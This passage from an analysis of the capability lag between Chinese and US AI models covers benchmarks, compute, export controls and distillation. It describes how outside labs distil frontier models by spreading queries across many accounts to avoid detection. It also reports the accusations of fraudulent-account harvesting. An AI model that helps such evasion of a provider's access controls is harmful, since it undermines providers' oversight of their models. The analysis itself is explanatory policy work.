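Moonshot's Kimi K3 then reached third place on the Artificial Analysis index in July, slightly behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to RANE's *Moonshot's K3 Matches Capabilities of Advanced U.S. AI Models* (2026). K3 was much further behind in cyber tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on a test of building attacks from known flaws in Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 did not manage the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any program, in any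 of 41 cases, while the best American models managed it in 20 on average.

Tests since September have found somewhat longer lags than Epoch AI's four-month figure, but they cover narrower skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in understanding pictures of furniture assembly (September) and six to seven months in cyber tasks (October). Neither test has an earlier result for comparison.

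The gap on the Artificial Analysis index also looks wider, but the June and November scores almost certainly come from different versions of the index. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reports 65 points for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1-Pro in late November, and warns of a lag of up to nine months. That 18-point gap is twice the nine-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 in June. But K3 ranked above GLM-5.2 in July, so its successor would be very unlikely to score four points less than GLM-5.2 on the same scale. The November scores show a large American lead on current tests, but they can't show that the lead has doubled.

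Members of Congress have argued that the lag is shrinking in cybersecurity, the area where they say it matters most. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China cites an American developer's September finding that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees conclude that nobody can still assume a safe margin of six months. Epoch AI's October estimate of the lag for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is only a month or two longer than that five-month gap, so the evidence conflicts less than the conclusions drawn from it.

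### What the tests miss

Developers can choose which test results they publish, as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, and train specifically for popular tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for. The gap between open and closed models was almost twice as large on the private tests. At that ratio, a reported lag of four months could be closer to eight. GLM-5.2 fits this pattern. It came within a few points of the best American models on public mathematics and science tests, but scored 42% on CAISI's private programming test, compared with 80% for Mythos Preview.

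Most rankings also leave out models that developers hold back. RANE notes that K3's third place excludes Mythos, and Tech Jack Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means* reports a similar caution from Epoch AI about its own estimate of the lag. American developers could therefore be further ahead in their laboratories than on the market. For example, in CAISI's July report, Mythos Preview scored 57% on the Chrome test, while Claude Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy, scored 38%.

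An average score is a poor measure of reliability on long tasks. K3 completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, so it had every skill the attack required, but the two best American models completed it in six and seven. Someone who needs the job done would care more about that difference than about a few points on an index. GLM-5.2 was as efficient as the best models over the first steps, then got stuck around step 11.

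Test scores also don't measure how many customers a developer has enough chips to serve. When Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it lacked chips, the ranking of its K3 model did not change.

Other errors make Chinese models look worse than they are. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which may configure them badly. AISI did little to adapt its tests to the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Users can also improve an open-weight model after its release. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) finds that the best modified versions repeatedly match or beat the originals on standard tests, although large models gain less from modification than small ones.

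Outside judgements of practical usefulness have improved too. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider GLM-5.3 and K3 capable of much of the programming work that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. They claim that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 for valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but the newer models are more useful than R1 was.

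### Why is the lag shorter than the compute gap suggests?

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, nearly six months after GPT-5, and it scored almost as high in Epoch AI's figures (148.2 against 150.0). Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute to train (6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP against 5.8 × 10²⁴). If algorithmic efficiency improves between threefold and tenfold a year, it would have improved by a factor of 1.7 to 3.0 between the two releases. By this rough calculation, a factor of about four to seven remains unexplained.

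Some of this saving may not be real. Epoch AI calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and K2.5's slightly lower score would account for part of the saving. Public tests may also overstate K2.5's ability. If its real lag was twice as long, its true equal would be a model like Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, which took about 5.7 times K2.5's compute by Epoch AI's estimate. Efficiency gains of six- or sevenfold a year, near the middle of the published estimates, would explain that whole difference. So if private tests are the better guide, much less of the saving needs another explanation.

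**Foreign chips.** Chinese developers have more compute than the export rules imply. Six models from 2026 show traces of Blackwell, which suggests that some developers had chips well above the legal ceiling. This helps explain how they could carry out their training runs, but not why K2.5 did so well with a small one. The estimate of 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for K2.5 already includes all the compute used, whatever its source.

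**Efficient methods.** Moonshot's own work contributed. The company says in its published description of K3 that a new design made the model about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. That is slightly below the industry's historical rate of threefold a year, though Moonshot's figure may leave out improvements in data. If Chinese developers are unusually efficient, their published designs explain only part of it.

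Followers can keep pace with general progress by using published research, and DeepSeek developed only a minority of the methods behind V3. But published research can't explain why a follower would progress faster than the leader, unless the leader overlooked something useful.

That leaves distillation, which could explain part of the remaining factor because it lets one company benefit from compute another company paid for.

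### How distillation works

Distillation originally meant training a small model to copy the probabilities that a larger one gives to every possible next word, which contain much more information than the chosen word alone. A developer can easily do this with its own models, as DeepSeek did when it combined its specialist models into V4. American companies do not usually reveal these probabilities, so outsiders have to train on the models' written answers.

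An outside lab prepares a large set of questions, such as programming tasks with automatic checks. It sends them to the stronger model, often through many accounts, because the provider's terms forbid this use and a single account would attract attention. The lab discards the wrong answers and trains its own model to predict the rest, one token at a time. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's attempts, and use the grades in reinforcement learning.

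The training itself costs little. Suppose that 200 million exchanges contain 2,000 useful tokens each, or 400 billion in total. Training a model the size of K3 on all of them would take

6 × 104.2 billion × 400 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP

or about 1 to 2.5% of the estimate for K3's pretraining. Those tokens can still be worth far more than the same amount of web text, because they show how a strong model solves exactly the problems that the developer chose.

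In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, its count had risen to nearly 200 million exchanges, which it attributed to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). OpenAI made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot.

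Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance, telling China's National Business Daily in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's design. According to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese developers train their models on answers from ChatGPT and other American models.

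The accusations come from competitors, who also decide which exchanges to count as suspicious. Even if the numbers are right, they measure how much text Chinese developers collected, not how much it improved their models. They are therefore not enough to establish the House committees' claim that much of China's apparent progress depends on extracted capabilities.

Reported delays after access became harder are better evidence. People familiar with Z.ai told Reuters that stronger safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had helped delay its next flagship, GLM-5.5, which has about three trillion parameters. Moonshot had also slowed down and turned to distilling models from Google and Meta. If blocking distillation delays a model, distillation must have been saving its developer time. But the sources are anonymous, and both companies have reason to blame outsiders for a delay.

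### What distillation can and cannot transfer

Distillation works well for style, the format of a good answer and problems that can be solved by recognisable methods. It works less well for factual knowledge, because the copier learns only the facts its questions bring up. American developers also tend to hide their models' full reasoning and show customers a summary, so a copier often sees the result without all the steps.

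Long tasks are another weak point. A model trained on a stronger model's successful attempts gets few examples of the mistakes it will make itself, so it may not learn how to recover from them. Developers can fix this with reinforcement learning, but that takes a lot of compute. This may be one reason Chinese models do better on short questions than on long network attacks. The Decoder suggests in a headline that distillation may explain K3's poor cyber results. That is plausible, since American providers block many requests for cyberattacks, which leaves less material to copy.

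A developer can't distil a model it can't use. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, so Z.ai is unlikely to have collected the model's answers on a large scale. If Z.ai's newest model did match Mythos Preview within five months, Z.ai probably relied on its own work or on later public models. Distillation can shorten a follower's lag, but it is a poor way to take the lead because the follower has to wait for a stronger model to appear.

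### What Chinese developers say about compute

Chinese developers have for years called compute their main limit. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese publication Waves in July 2024 that the company's problem had been the embargo on advanced chips, never money. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training compute than the leading closed models had.

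At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, warned that the gap with the leading American models might be widening, despite the excitement about China's open-weight releases. Justin Lin, then the technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. He said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research.

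These statements are somewhat credible because they were commercially inconvenient. Z.ai had listed its shares in Hong Kong only two days earlier. But complaints about scarce chips can also help a company win state support. The measurements since January neither confirm nor refute Tang's warning.

After the November 2026 rule on remote access, a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company prefers to rent chips abroad and that capacity in China could not replace them. Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. If it loses all its foreign compute, it expects the gap between releases to grow from six months to a year or more, which would delay Kimi K4 until about mid-2027.

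Moonshot is already looking for replacements. It has tried to rent more compute in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. GSMinfo reports that Moonshot also gave up a $150 million agreement for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

Z.ai adapted to the delay of GLM-5.5 by releasing GLM-5.4, which uses an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai claims that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and GLM-5.2 performed worse on CAISI's tests than Z.ai had claimed.

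### Did the controls make China's AI more open?

Controls may also have changed how Chinese developers work. Jin and colleagues studied whether US restrictions coincided with a move towards open-weight models and open-source software. They combined policy documents, model releases, research papers and patents with data from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The GitHub data included counts of forks, which are copies programmers make to use or change a project.

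Around major US policy events, forks of language-model projects associated with China rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American projects. The difference amounts to about seven extra forks per project per year, and it was largest around export controls on chips. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers shifted towards subjects such as compressing models and running them efficiently.

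The comparison with American projects removes influences that affected both countries equally, but other things changed at the same time. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first chip rule and does not offer it in China. Chinese programmers would therefore have had a reason to turn to open models even with unlimited chips. The Chinese government had also promoted open-source software before the controls. Jin and colleagues therefore describe an association and do not claim to have proved that the restrictions caused the change.

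Forks also measure activity rather than capability. A more active community could help Chinese developers find better methods, but the study can't show that the controls shortened the lag, or that they didn't lengthen it.

### Why the lag can't yet settle the effect of the controls

Epoch AI's measurements of the Chinese lag start in 2023, after the first chip rule, so they include no baseline from before the controls. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be today without the controls. A seven-month lag could mean that the controls failed, or that they kept Chinese developers from catching up.

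Chips also keep working for years after a ban, as DeepSeek's H800s did, and a stockpile of foreign memory has kept Huawei's production going.

A simple example shows how this delays the effect. Suppose that a follower has a fifth of the leader's compute when a complete ban begins. The leader's compute then triples every year, the follower's stays the same, and better algorithms give both another factor of three. The leader's effective compute grows ninefold a year, so the lag at the start is

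ln 5 / ln 9 ≈ 0.73 years

or about nine months. On the first day of the ban the lag is exactly what it would have been without one. After two years the leader has 45 times as much compute and the lag is about 21 months. Real controls are much leakier, so the lag should grow more slowly. An increase of two or three months a year would be hard to detect with tests that disagree by four months about a single model.

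The United States has never kept the same export controls long enough for a clear trend to emerge in how far Chinese models lag. The lag so far reflects a mix of different rules, along with a good deal of chip smuggling and renting of chips abroad.

The new limit on rented chips will take time to affect the models that people can test. Foreign data centres have until February 2027 to obtain licences for their existing Chinese customers, and developers need months to train and release a model. Late releases of GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 would be the earliest sign. But it would be hard to tell whether the chip rule or the crackdown on distillation had caused the delays, because the crackdown had already slowed both companies before the rule took effect.
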